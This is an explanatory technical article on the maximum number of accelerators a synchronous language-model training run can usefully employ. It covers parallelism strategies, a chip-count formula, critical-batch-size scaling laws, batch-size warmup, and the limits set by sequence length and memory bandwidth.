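# The maximum number of accelerators one synchronous training run can usefully employ

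## What limits the number of chips in one training run

Developers train a large language model by having it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error. This is mostly matrix arithmetic, which developers spread over many chips called accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The number of chips per run has grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 8 GPUs and 12 hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 GPUs and about two months.

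Developers could also let a run last longer, but training runs rarely exceed six months, according to Epoch AI, because a longer run risks producing an outdated model on outdated hardware. With the duration roughly fixed, the size of a run depends on how many chips can work on it at once. That number is limited because all chips in synchronous training contribute to the same series of weight updates, and each update can usefully process only so much data and be divided into only so many parallel computations.

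### One training step

Each training step uses a batch of token sequences to update the model's weights. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide based on more than 4,000 scaling experiments, puts the usual batch for recent language models at 4 to 60 million tokens. In the forward pass, the chips run the sequences through the model's layers in order and compare the predictions with the actual text to compute the loss, a measure of error. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Because each chip has processed only its own share of the batch, the chips then exchange and average their gradients in an operation called all-reduce. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, then updates the weights, and the next step starts from the new values.

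Chips can exchange many of the gradients during the backward pass, because the last layers' gradients are ready while the chips are still computing those of earlier layers. But the training steps must run one after another, because each needs the weights the previous one produced. The run's duration is therefore the number of steps times the time per step.

More chips can shorten a training run in two ways. They can process a larger batch in the same time, which gives a more accurate gradient and may reduce the number of steps, or they can split the same batch into smaller parts and finish each step sooner.

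### Dividing the work among chips

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch and combine their gradients once per update. Each copy, together with the chips that hold it, is called a replica.

A replica of a small model can fit on one chip, but a replica of a large model needs more than one. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) estimates that training Llama 405B on sequences of 8,000 tokens takes about 12,865 gigabytes of memory. About four-fifths of that holds the optimizer state and the activations, which are intermediate results reused in the backward pass. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so memory alone would require about 160 of them, although memory-saving methods reduce that number.

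Developers therefore split the model, or the work within a replica, by four further methods:

- Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into pieces on different chips, which have to exchange partial results after every one or two matrix multiplications.
- Pipeline parallelism places consecutive groups of layers on different chips. The replica's data passes through them in small portions, called microbatches, so that the groups can work at the same time.
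- Context parallelism divides the tokens of one sequence among chips. Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, still needs the whole sequence, so the chips pass blocks of intermediate results around a ring or regroup them, as *HyDra* (2026), a paper on training with long sequences, describes.
- Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through a few of many sub-networks ("experts"). It puts different experts on different chips.

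Fully sharded data parallelism, a variant of data parallelism, splits the stored weights across all replicas and fetches each layer when a chip needs it. This saves a great deal of memory, but every replica still processes its own part of the batch, so it does not change how many replicas the batch can be divided among.

### What "usefully" means

An extra chip can shorten a run and still be a poor investment, for either of two unrelated reasons.

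One limit is that larger batches eventually waste data. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate, and averaging over more sequences reduces the noise. Once the estimate is good, further sequences hardly change the direction of the update. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue et al., 2018) counted the steps that a range of models needed to reach a target error at different batch sizes. In every case, doubling the batch at first halved the number of steps, then saved less, and eventually saved nothing. The experiments predate today's large language models, so the pattern is more likely to apply to them than the specific batch sizes are.

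Suppose doubling the batch size cuts the number of training steps by a quarter instead of a half. The run then processes 1.5 times as many tokens, so twice as many chips take three-quarters of the original time, even if all of them stay busy. The batch size beyond which this loss becomes serious is called the critical batch size. Studies differ in how they measure it and in the threshold they use for serious loss.

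The other reason is that chips spend time waiting. If the batch stays the same, each added chip leaves less arithmetic for the rest, but communication does not shrink in proportion, so utilization (the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate used for the model's own calculations) falls. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* lists the causes: time spent on communication, fast chips waiting for slow ones, idle time at the two ends of the pipeline, and matrices too small for a chip to process efficiently.

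*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) measured this loss directly by keeping the batch at 32 sequences while going from 2 to 32 servers of eight H100s each. The overheads became especially apparent above 32 GPUs, where there was less than one sequence per GPU and the model had to be split. In larger tests, with Llama models of 7 and 70 billion parameters on 512 to 2,048 GPUs, utilization dropped by more than 30%. If that is a relative drop over the whole range, four times as many GPUs did at most 2.8 times as much work in the same time.

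Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimate that when network or memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the chips then makes the run about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast, and a developer in a hurry might still pay for that speedup.

Adding chips eventually stops making a training step faster, because the layers have to run in order and every matrix multiplication takes a minimum time to start and deliver its result, however small a piece each chip has. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two multiplications per block of the model in each direction, so a step takes at least 4 × blocks × latency. With 120 blocks and a latency of 9 microseconds, that comes to 4.3 milliseconds. Once a run reaches this floor, doubling the chips only halves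 utilization. The number of steps also has a floor, since Shallue and colleagues found that larger batches eventually stop reducing it. A run that has reached both floors cannot go faster on any number of chips. The runs of 2024 were far from the latency floor, as a single multiplication typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds. The two gradual losses begin at much smaller numbers of chips, so they determine the practical ceiling.

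### The basic formula

Batch size limits how many GPUs data parallelism can use, as an example from Hugging Face shows. A developer wants batches of 4 million tokens in sequences of about 4,000 tokens, which makes 1,024 sequences, and each GPU has memory for two sequences at a time. Each GPU makes four passes per update if there are 128 GPUs, and one pass if there are 512. A developer with more GPUs must leave some unused, enlarge the batch, or give each GPU less per pass. At one sequence per pass, the batch can be spread across 1,024 GPUs, which is the limit of data parallelism over whole sequences for this batch size.

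Once each replica consists of several chips, the count becomes

N = [B / (s × u × m)] × TP × PP × CP

Here B is the batch size in tokens and s is the sequence length, so B/s is the number of sequences per update. Each replica processes m microbatches of u sequences per update, so the bracket gives the number of replicas. TP, PP and CP are the degrees of tensor, pipeline and context parallelism, meaning the number of ways each method divides the work, and their product is the number of chips in one replica. The formula combines two rules from NVIDIA's software documentation. *Batching* defines the batch size in sequences as microbatch size times replicas times passes per update, and the *Parallelisms Guide* calculates the number of replicas as total chips divided by TP × PP × CP.

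Take a batch of 1,048,576 tokens and sequences of 4,096 tokens, with u = 1, m = 4, TP = 8, PP = 4 and CP = 1. The batch contains 256 sequences. Each replica processes four of them per update, which makes 64 replicas, and each replica has 8 × 4 × 1 = 32 chips. The run occupies 2,048 chips. Small changes to the inputs move the result a long way:

| Change to the example | Replicas | Chips per replica | Chips in all |
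|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 32 | 2,048 |
| Batch doubled to 2,097,152 tokens | 128 | 32 | 4,096 |
| Sequence length doubled to 8,192 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Sequence length 8,192 and CP = 2 | 32 | 64 | 2,048 |
| One microbatch per replica (m = 1) | 256 | 32 | 8,192 |

Doubling the sequence length halves the number of replicas, but context parallelism lets the run use as many chips as before by splitting each sequence in two. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, therefore treats context parallelism as another kind of data parallelism.

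The formula holds for badly planned runs as well as good ones, as the last row shows. With a single microbatch, only one of the four groups of layers can work at any moment, so on the simplest pipeline schedule the chips are idle 75% of the time, compared with 43% in the original example. Four times as many chips would make the run only 1.75 times as fast, before accounting for communication time. The formula gives a ceiling only when its inputs are at their limits: the largest batch that does not waste too much data, and the least work per replica and the most chips per replica that keep utilization acceptable.

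The training run for Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, had the same structure. It used 64 replicas of 64 GPUs each (TP = 8, PP = 8), for a total of 4,096 GPUs. Its batch was 4,194,304 tokens, so each replica processed 65,536 tokens per update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, for illustration, that each replica split these into 32 microbatches of 2,048 tokens. If so, the batch could have been divided among more replicas, but the pipelines would have been idle for more of the time.

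Expert parallelism does not appear in the formula because it normally reuses chips already counted in the other factors. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes a layout with TP = 4, CP = 2, PP = 4 and 8 replicas, for a total of 256 GPUs. In that layout, older software could spread the experts over at most 8 GPUs and NVIDIA's newer arrangement can spread them over 64, but the total is 256 either way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph multiply by an expert-parallel degree, but their data-parallel degree counts only the copies of each expert, so the product still includes each chip only once. Multiplying by the expert-parallel degree while using the ordinary data-parallel degree would count chips twice.

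### A ceiling for each run

The maximum number of chips varies between training runs because it depends on the model, the data and the hardware. The critical batch size grows as the loss falls, so a run can use more chips near its end than at its start. Teams also tend to lengthen the sequences late in training, which reduces the number of usable chips unless they add context parallelism. Wider models have larger matrices to divide, and faster links between chips allow finer division. The ceiling is also higher for a developer who accepts 20% wasted tokens than for one who accepts 5%. A figure for the ceiling means little without the model size, the token count, the assumed batch-size rule and the share of wasted tokens the developer will tolerate.

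The formula does not include the length of the run, which must be checked separately. Training the example model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 954,000 updates, so a three-month deadline allows roughly 8 seconds for each. If 2,048 chips cannot complete an update in that time, the developer must either miss the deadline or exceed the ceiling on chips and accept the waste.

The calculation starts from the batch size, B. How To Scale Your Model describes practitioners doing the same, taking a batch size from scaling laws and then looking for a way to fit it on a large number of chips. B comes from an estimate of the critical batch size for a given number of training tokens. The sequence length and the minimum work per chip then determine the number of replicas, and the model's shape and the network determine how many chips each replica can use. The resulting number of chips, N, has to pass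 the three-month test, with allowance for latency and hardware failures, before it can be applied to a published run, a run of 2026 size or the larger ones that may follow. Comparing N with the world's stock of AI chips also requires converting it into H100-equivalents, a unit for adding up chips of different speeds.

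## Estimating the critical batch size

The critical batch size depends on how noisy the gradient is. Doubling the batch halves the variance of the gradient estimate. As long as noise dominates, an update based on twice the data makes about twice the progress. That gain fades as the noise becomes small compared with the gradient.

### The trade-off between updates and data

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula that later studies still use. They treated the loss around the current weights as a quadratic surface and worked out the best step along a noisy gradient. Noise pushes the weights in random directions, some of them uphill, so a noisier gradient calls for a shorter step. With the best step, one update lowers the loss by

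ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

Here ΔL_max is the drop in loss that a noise-free gradient would give. B_noise, the gradient noise scale, is the ratio of noise to signal in the gradient, expressed as a batch size. An update with a batch of size B_noise reduces the loss half as much as one with an infinitely large batch.

The number of updates a run needs, S, is inversely proportional to the progress per update, so it is proportional to 1 + B_noise/B. The amount of data, E, is B times S. Combining the two and eliminating B gives

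(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of updates a run would need with an unlimited batch, and E_min is the data it would need with a very small one. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. A run whose batch is x times the critical size needs 1 + x times the minimum data and 1 + 1/x times the minimum number of updates:

| Batch size as a multiple of the critical size | Updates, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
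|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data. At four times that batch size, it needs 1.25 times the minimum number of updates and 5 times the minimum data. If four times as many chips keep the time per update the same, the run is 1.6 times as fast as at the critical batch size and uses 2.5 times the compute.

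A run at the critical batch size, defined this way, processes twice the data it needs. Limiting the extra data to 20% reduces the batch to one-fifth of the critical size. Training then uses 40% less compute than a run at the critical size but takes three times as long. Because the number of replicas is proportional to the batch size, the stricter limit also cuts the maximum number of chips to one-fifth.

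The derivation assumes a well-tuned learning rate and covers only one update, but the resulting curve fits most results from complete training runs well. McCandlish and colleagues trained image classifiers, a small language model and game-playing agents at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each size, and counted the updates and data needed to reach various levels of performance. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a simple image-compression model to at least 10 million observations for an agent playing the video game Dota 2. The formula describes how training behaves around the critical batch size, but the value must be measured.

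### Measuring gradient noise

Measuring the gradient noise directly takes the least compute. If curvature is the same in every direction, the noise scale simplifies to the total variance of the gradient across training examples divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Developers can estimate both quantities during an ordinary run by measuring the gradient at two batch sizes. At batch size B, the squared length of the measured gradient is, on average, the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance divided by B, so the two measurements give two equations with two unknowns.

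The noise scale came within an order of magnitude of the critical batch size on most of the 2018 tasks, and OpenAI mentioned it in its report on GPT-3. This proxy works much worse for recent language models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the noise scale with a direct measurement of the critical batch size for OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7B model it did not follow the same trend over training.

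The derivation that estimates the critical batch size from the simple noise scale has been criticized for two assumptions that fail in practice. First, it assumes plain gradient descent, while developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each component of the gradient by its recent size. Second, it assumes equal curvature in all directions, and if that is false, nobody knows what factor converts the simple noise scale into a batch size. Gradient noise still explains why a limit exists, but calculating a chip count requires a measured critical batch size.

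Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly by starting several short branches from each saved checkpoint of a finished run. They gave each branch a different batch size, scaled its learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and trained it on 2 billion tokens. They defined the local critical batch size as the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller one. This method takes far less compute than a set of complete runs, and it shows how the critical batch size changes over training.

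The result depends on two rather arbitrary settings, the tolerance of 0.01 and the length of the branches. The tolerance was chosen without a statistical test. The paper notes that longer branches might give higher values, since a large batch would have more time to recover from the switch. The method also assumes that a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will not fall behind later.

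### Training to a target loss

A slower but more reliable method is to train complete runs at different batch sizes and count the updates each one needs to reach the same loss. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) did this for models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using Adam, sequences of 512 tokens and batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences. The target for each model was the loss that a run with 256 sequences per batch reached after training on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that minimizes loss for a fixed amount of compute.

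Developers normally lower the learning rate towards a planned end point, but in such an experiment nobody knows beforehand when a run will reach its target. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights, which in their tests matched the usual schedules, especially at large batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which a run needs 20% more data to reach the target than a run with a batch size of 256 sequences.

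Three sets of runs separated the effect of model size from that of data:

- When model and data grew together, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47th power of model size.
- When all models trained towards losses reachable with 3.07 billion tokens, it grew only as the 0.087th power of model size.
- When a 302-million-parameter model trained on different amounts of data, from about 1.7 to 25 billion tokens, it grew as the 0.47th power of the data.

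The amount of data therefore accounts for almost all of the growth. Theory partly supports this. As a network becomes very wide, its training behaviour approaches a limit that does not depend on width, so the critical batch size should stop depending on width too. The paper also proves that, in a simplified linear regression problem, the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data under certain conditions.

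The weak effect of model size may still matter for very large models. With an exponent of 0.087, the critical batch size would grow by a factor of about 1.9 between 302 million and 400 billion parameters. The theory suggests that the effect fades before that size, but no run in this study was large enough to show this.

In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues repeated the sweep on a 151-million-parameter model with sequences of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The curves were very similar when batch size was measured in tokens. At least over this range, the limit applies to the number of tokens per batch. For the chip formula, this means that longer sequences leave fewer sequences per batch to divide among replicas.

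*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found a similar law by a different method. The team, at the chip maker Cerebras, trained about 400 models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, with sequences of 2,048 tokens, a cleaner dataset and a learning rate that fell to zero. For each batch size, they trained on several amounts of data and fitted a curve of loss against tokens. They used these curves to estimate how much data each batch size would need to reach a given loss, then fitted the 2018 trade-off to those estimates. Their law for the critical batch size, in sequences, is 0.0471 × D^0.462, where D is the data a run would need with a small batch. As in the original definition, a run at the critical batch size needs twice this minimum.

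They also checked the law on their largest model, which has 3.3 billion parameters. Two runs ended at almost the same loss, one with 2,016 sequences per batch and 23 tokens per parameter, the other with 4,032 sequences per batch and 30 tokens per parameter. Solving the trade-off formula for these two runs gives a critical batch size of about 4,610 sequences, or 9.4 million tokens. The law gives about 4,250 sequences, 8% lower.

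### The coefficient of Zhang's law

Other researchers quote the law of Zhang and colleagues with two different coefficients. Epoch AI gives it as 17.75 × D^0.47, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) as 22.91 × D^0.47, both with D and the result in tokens. The original paper contains 22.91, but its caption gives D in billions. For 30 billion tokens, that formula yields 113, while the table under the caption lists 2,833.

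The table makes sense if D is in millions and the result is in sequences of 512 tokens. The formula then reproduces the listed values to within about 3%, a difference that rounding of the exponent explains. Converting both units to tokens gives

B = 22.91 × 512 × (D / 1,000,000)^0.47 = 17.75 × D^0.47

Epoch AI's version is therefore correct. The other reading gives batches 29% too large, an error small enough to overlook. The error probably did little harm in the 2025 paper that used this reading for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens, because the researchers cut the result by 20% and then rounded down to a power of two.

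Bergsma and colleagues made the same substitution and concluded that Zhang's coefficient was 19% above their own once both used the same threshold. Zhang's appendix allows a cleaner comparison because it lists the fitted S_min and E_min for each model. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, these are 3,897 updates and 43.4 million sequences (22.2 billion tokens), so the critical batch size under the 2018 definition is 5.7 million tokens. *Power Lines* gives 5.8 million for the same amount of data. For the 604-million-parameter model, the two estimates agree to within 1%. The two teams therefore found nearly the same values at 10 to 22 billion tokens, despite using different data, sequence lengths and learning-rate schedules.

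They agree less well on the rate of growth. Zhang's values for the three smaller models are 11 to 32% below the Cerebras law, so his five models give an exponent of about 0.6 under the 2018 definition. The published exponent is lower, at 0.47, because the 20% threshold is relative to a batch of 256 sequences. This adds a constant 307 sequences to every result and flattens the curve at the small end. Bergsma and colleagues also report an exponent of 0.49 to 0.53 when they fit all their points instead of only the small runs.

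Zhang and colleagues also give laws for thresholds of 10% and 50%, but these seem unreliable. At 3 billion tokens, the 50% law gives a batch only about 5% larger than the 20% law does, while their own trade-off curves suggest it should be about twice as large.

### Predictions for 3, 15 and 50 trillion tokens

The three studies define and measure the limit as follows, with all batch sizes converted to tokens:

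| Study | Threshold | Result | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% more data than at 256 sequences | 17.75 × D^0.47 | 302 million parameters for the data law | 1.7–25 billion tokens |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Twice the minimum data | 96.5 × D^0.462 | 111 million to 3.3 billion | 2–140 billion tokens where they compared many batch sizes |
| Merrill and colleagues | Loss more than 0.01 higher after 2 billion tokens | No law; levels off near 16.8 million | OLMo 1B and 7B | Checkpoints up to about 2 trillion tokens |

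The next table applies the two laws to larger runs. Dividing the Cerebras law's batch size by five converts it to the 20% threshold. D is again the data a small-batch run would need, so a run at the batch size shown would process 20% or 100% more, depending on the threshold. The last two columns give the number of tokens relative to the most used in each set of experiments.

| D | Zhang, 20% extra data | Bergsma, 20% extra data | Bergsma, 100% extra data | Beyond Zhang's data | Beyond Bergsma's data |
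|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion | 13.0 million | 11.2 million | 56 million | 120 times | 21 times |
| 15 trillion | 27.7 million | 23.6 million | 118 million | 610 times | 110 times |
| 50 trillion | 48.7 million | 41.1 million | 206 million | 2,000 times | 360 times |

Every entry is an extrapolation. The two laws stay within 20% of each other, which shows only that their exponents are similar. Other exponents fitted to the same data change the prediction considerably. Starting from the measured 3.3-billion-parameter point, exponents of 0.49 to 0.53 would put the critical batch size for 15 trillion tokens at about 150 to 185 million tokens, instead of 118 million. Starting from Zhang's largest model with an exponent of 0.6, it would be about 280 million. At the 20% threshold, the range is roughly 24 to 57 million tokens.

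In the OLMo measurements, however, the only ones that extend past a trillion tokens, the local critical batch size levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The critical batch size of a whole run is a kind of average over its local values, so if those stop growing, it cannot keep growing with the square root of the data. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the growth they observed is compatible with the power laws. Their loss threshold differs from the others, so their numbers do not contradict the table, but the levelling off raises doubt about its last row.

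For the 15-trillion-token case, a reasonable central estimate is a batch of about 25 million tokens if the developer accepts using 20% more data. This estimate could be off by perhaps a factor of two either way. A developer willing to double the data could use a batch about five times as large.

The laws also affect which model a developer should train to finish quickly. Since more data raises the critical batch size, a smaller model trained on more tokens can use more data parallelism than a larger model trained with the same compute. Doubling the tokens raises the critical batch size by about 38% under the Cerebras law. In runs with large batches, Bergsma and colleagues found that models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter beat models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter on both time and compute. This holds if the time per update is proportional to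 the size of the model. If a developer could speed up each replica of a larger model by spreading it over more chips without losing efficiency, larger models trained on less data would finish sooner.

### Growth during a run and batch-size warmup

The critical batch size rises during a run because the average gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the differences between the gradients of individual examples stay about the same, so the ratio of noise to signal goes up. McCandlish and colleagues typically saw it grow tenfold or more within a run. In their ImageNet image-classification runs, the noise scale went from 2,000 to 100,000 images during the main phase of training and reached hundreds of thousands, even millions, at the end.

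Models of different sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss. Larger models reached higher noise scales because they reached lower losses. In both the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, the critical batch size started close to zero, rose quickly and then flattened.

A batch that suits the end of a run is therefore too large for its beginning. Batch-size warmup starts with a small batch and enlarges it as the critical size grows. Merrill and colleagues tested it on a new OLMo 1B run of 608 billion tokens. They began with 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, doubled the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, and multiplied the learning rate by the square root of two each time. For comparison, they trained two models with constant batch sizes, one of 1,024 sequences and the other of 4,096. All three models then trained on another 50 billion tokens while the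 learning rate fell to zero.

| Run | Updates saved | Loss after main training | Loss after the final phase | Error on question sets after the final phase (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1,024 sequences | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| Warmup from 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| Constant 4,096 sequences | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

The warmup run had the lowest final loss and used 43% fewer updates than the small-batch run. The evidence that warmup was necessary is weaker, because the run that used the large batch from the start saved 75% of the updates and its final loss was only 0.002 above that of the small-batch run. All the differences in final loss are smaller than the paper's tolerance of 0.01, and there was only one run of each kind. On the question sets, the small-batch run assigned the most probability to the correct answers and the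 large-batch run the least. A larger batch may therefore hurt performance in ways that the training loss does not show.

Warmup also limits how long a run can use its maximum number of chips. If the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch, so that each update takes equally long, the OLMo run would spend about 46% of its main training time at the smallest batch, 46% at the middle one and 7% at the largest. Its average batch would be about 7 million tokens, or 42% of the maximum. It could then usefully employ about 1.7 times as many chips as the small-batch run on average, and four times as many at its peak.

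However, developers usually have a fixed number of chips. Early in the run, they can give each chip less work and accept lower utilization, lend some chips to another job, or use the full batch and waste some data. The OLMo comparison suggests that the last option wastes little data at this scale, even though the full batch exceeded the measured critical size for the first 503 billion of the 608 billion tokens.

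### Optimal batch size

The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed model and a fixed amount of data. Unlike the critical batch size, it does not take training time into account. In practice, the loss gets worse again below a certain batch size, although the trade-off formula predicts that the smallest possible batch is always best.

Bergsma and colleagues give the example of a model with 610 million parameters trained on 12.1 billion tokens. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, was tuned separately for each batch size. The loss was 2.579 at 63 sequences, 2.563 at 252, 2.637 at 2,016 and 2.891 at 8,064. The optimal batch size was therefore 252 sequences, or about half a million tokens. Their law gives a critical batch size of about 2,140 sequences for this amount of data. A developer who used the optimal batch size instead of the critical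 one would have only about an eighth as many sequences to divide among replicas.

They do not know why very small batches do worse, but suggest that other optimizer settings need tuning at those sizes. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this when they got substantially better results at batches below about 262,000 tokens by having Adam average the size of past gradients over a longer period. The apparent optimum may therefore come partly from using settings that suit larger batches.

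In the Cerebras experiments, the optimal batch size grew as roughly the 0.38th power of the amount of data, more slowly than the critical batch size. The gap between the two should therefore widen in larger runs.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published a different law in 2024. As Bergsma and colleagues quote it, the optimal batch size in tokens is 0.292 × C^0.3271, where C is the training compute in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). C is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, C is 3.6 × 10^25 and the optimal batch size is 67 million tokens. That is more than twice the critical batch size at 20% extra data and a little over half the critical batch size at 100% extra data. Over a range of modern model sizes, Bergsma and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek's values usually fell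 between their own optimal and critical values.

The DeepSeek law also increases the batch by 25% for every doubling of model size at constant data. The Cerebras experiments do not support this. In those experiments, optimal batch size was related to compute only among runs with the same model size or the same number of tokens per parameter, while a law based on data alone fitted all the runs. DeepSeek's law is a poor substitute for the critical batch size when estimating the maximum number of chips, because it may overstate the useful batch size for a very large model and does not estimate how much data would be wasted by a batch larger than the one it predicts.

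### Other optimizers and sparse models

All of these measurements for language models used Adam or its close variant AdamW, and the choice of optimizer can change the result. Zhang and colleagues varied momentum, which makes each update follow a running average of recent gradients. Training without momentum took only slightly more updates at a batch size of 64 sequences, but the gap grew with every doubling of the batch. Weight decay had little effect on the critical batch size. They also cite a 2019 analysis of a noisy quadratic model in which the critical batch size rose with preconditioning, which adjusts the step in each direction to the curvature of the loss.

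Optimizers such as Shampoo and Muon transform the update to a whole weight matrix, whereas Adam rescales its entries one by one. Shampoo and Muon may make better use of an accurate gradient, which is the main reason to expect them to benefit from larger batches. None of the three studies included either optimizer, and Bergsma and colleagues warn that their results on weight decay may not carry over to Shampoo.

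LAMB, an older optimizer designed for large batches, seems to have run into the same limit as Adam. Its developers used it to train BERT, an early language model, on 85 billion tokens. They raised the batch from the original 65,000 tokens to about 4 million and cut the training time from three days to 76 minutes, but saw no further speedup when they went from 8.4 to 16.8 million. Bergsma and colleagues estimate the critical batch size for this run at about 12 million tokens. LAMB mainly adds a separate step size for each layer to Adam, so this result is only weak evidence about optimizers that handle curvature differently.

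Mixture-of-experts models could also tolerate larger batches, because the gradient for each expert's weights is based on fewer tokens and is much noisier than the gradient for weights that every token uses. If each token passes through 8 of 256 experts and the load is even, each expert receives one thirty-second of the batch, or 875,000 tokens from a batch of 28 million. The attention layers still process the whole batch, so the gain for the whole model must be smaller than 32-fold and could be slight.

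The published laws cannot settle this because all three studies used dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. The Chinese model family Qwen2.5's developers reported studying how the optimal batch size grows in both dense and mixture-of-experts models but, according to Bergsma and colleagues, gave no further details.

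## Sequence length, minimum work per chip and the number of replicas

The critical batch size in the OLMo measurements levelled off near 16.8 million tokens. If each replica needs at least one whole sequence, a batch of that size can supply at most 2,048 replicas when sequences are 8,192 tokens long, but only 16 when they are about a million tokens long.

Developers increasingly need long sequences to train models that can work through videos or large collections of documents. NVIDIA cites models with context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 128,000 to more than 10 million tokens. Longer sequences probably do not allow larger batches, since Zhang and colleagues found that sequence length had almost no effect on the usable batch size, at least up to 4,096 tokens. More data parallelism does not help either. *Scaling Video Training with Parallelism* (Chen, Wang and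 colleagues, 2026) explains that it gives more samples to more workers, which leaves a single very long video as large as before.

### Splitting a sequence

Context parallelism splits a sequence across chips, so each chip no longer has to process at least one whole sequence. The split doesn't affect the linear layers, which hold most of the weights, because they process each token independently.

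Attention is different because it combines information across tokens. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, then compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the results to weight their values. A chip that holds the last eighth of a sequence therefore needs the keys and values of the other seven-eighths. In ring attention, each chip computes with one block of keys and values while it receives the next from its neighbour. NVIDIA describes this traffic as fine-grained and sensitive to latency.

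A chip uses each arriving block once for every token it holds, so halving the number of tokens halves the arithmetic it has to do while the next block arrives. Context parallelism therefore works well only if each chip holds a fairly large piece of the sequence.

In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (November 2026), Fan, Narayanan and colleagues reported how far Nvidia had taken this method. They ran a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters on 512 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 GPUs. They made the sequences 128 times longer while keeping the batch at 4.2 million tokens, or 8,192 per GPU. Speeds are in trillions of floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s).

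| Tokens per sequence | Sequences per batch | GPUs per sequence | Seconds per update | TFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 512 | 1 | 5.1 | 1,258 |
| 65,536 | 64 | 8 | 7.0 | 1,127 |
| 262,144 | 16 | 32 | 12.4 | 1,018 |
| 1,048,576 | 4 | 128 | 35.8 | 883 |

If sequences had not been split, the last batch would have supplied work for only four replicas. Context parallelism kept all 512 GPUs working at 70% of their short-sequence speed. Each update took seven times as long, mostly because it required about five times as much arithmetic. Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so its arithmetic per token grows with the length of the sequence.

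Splitting the sequences caused only part of the 30% loss of speed. Attention also went from 3% to 64% of all GPU activity, and it ran in 16-bit precision, while the other large matrix multiplications used faster 8-bit arithmetic. The exchange of keys and values that splitting requires took 12.5 times as long at a million tokens as at 65,536, and almost none of it overlapped with computation. Each of the longest sequences spanned two racks, so part of this traffic used the slower network between them.

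Fan and colleagues could hardly have avoided the splitting, because the GPUs were already using 272 to 290 of their 298 gigabytes of memory. These were speed tests with an artificially even load on the experts, so they did not measure how well a model learns from such batches.

Once developers can split sequences, the number of usable chips depends on the minimum number of tokens a chip can process efficiently. Data movement between a chip and its memory, and between chips, determines this minimum.

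### Memory bandwidth

A chip has to load numbers from memory before it can multiply them. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 10^15 multiply-accumulates (a multiplication followed by an addition) per second, and its memory can move 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. It therefore needs to perform about 299 multiply-accumulates for every byte it moves to keep its arithmetic units busy. The ratio of arithmetic to data movement is called arithmetic intensity.

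Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × K × N multiply-accumulates. If the chip reads both inputs and writes the result once, at one byte per number, it moves MK + KN + MN bytes. Arithmetic and memory traffic take equally long when

1/M + 1/K + 1/N = 1/299

For square matrices, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate a side of about 896. Smaller ones leave the arithmetic units waiting for data.

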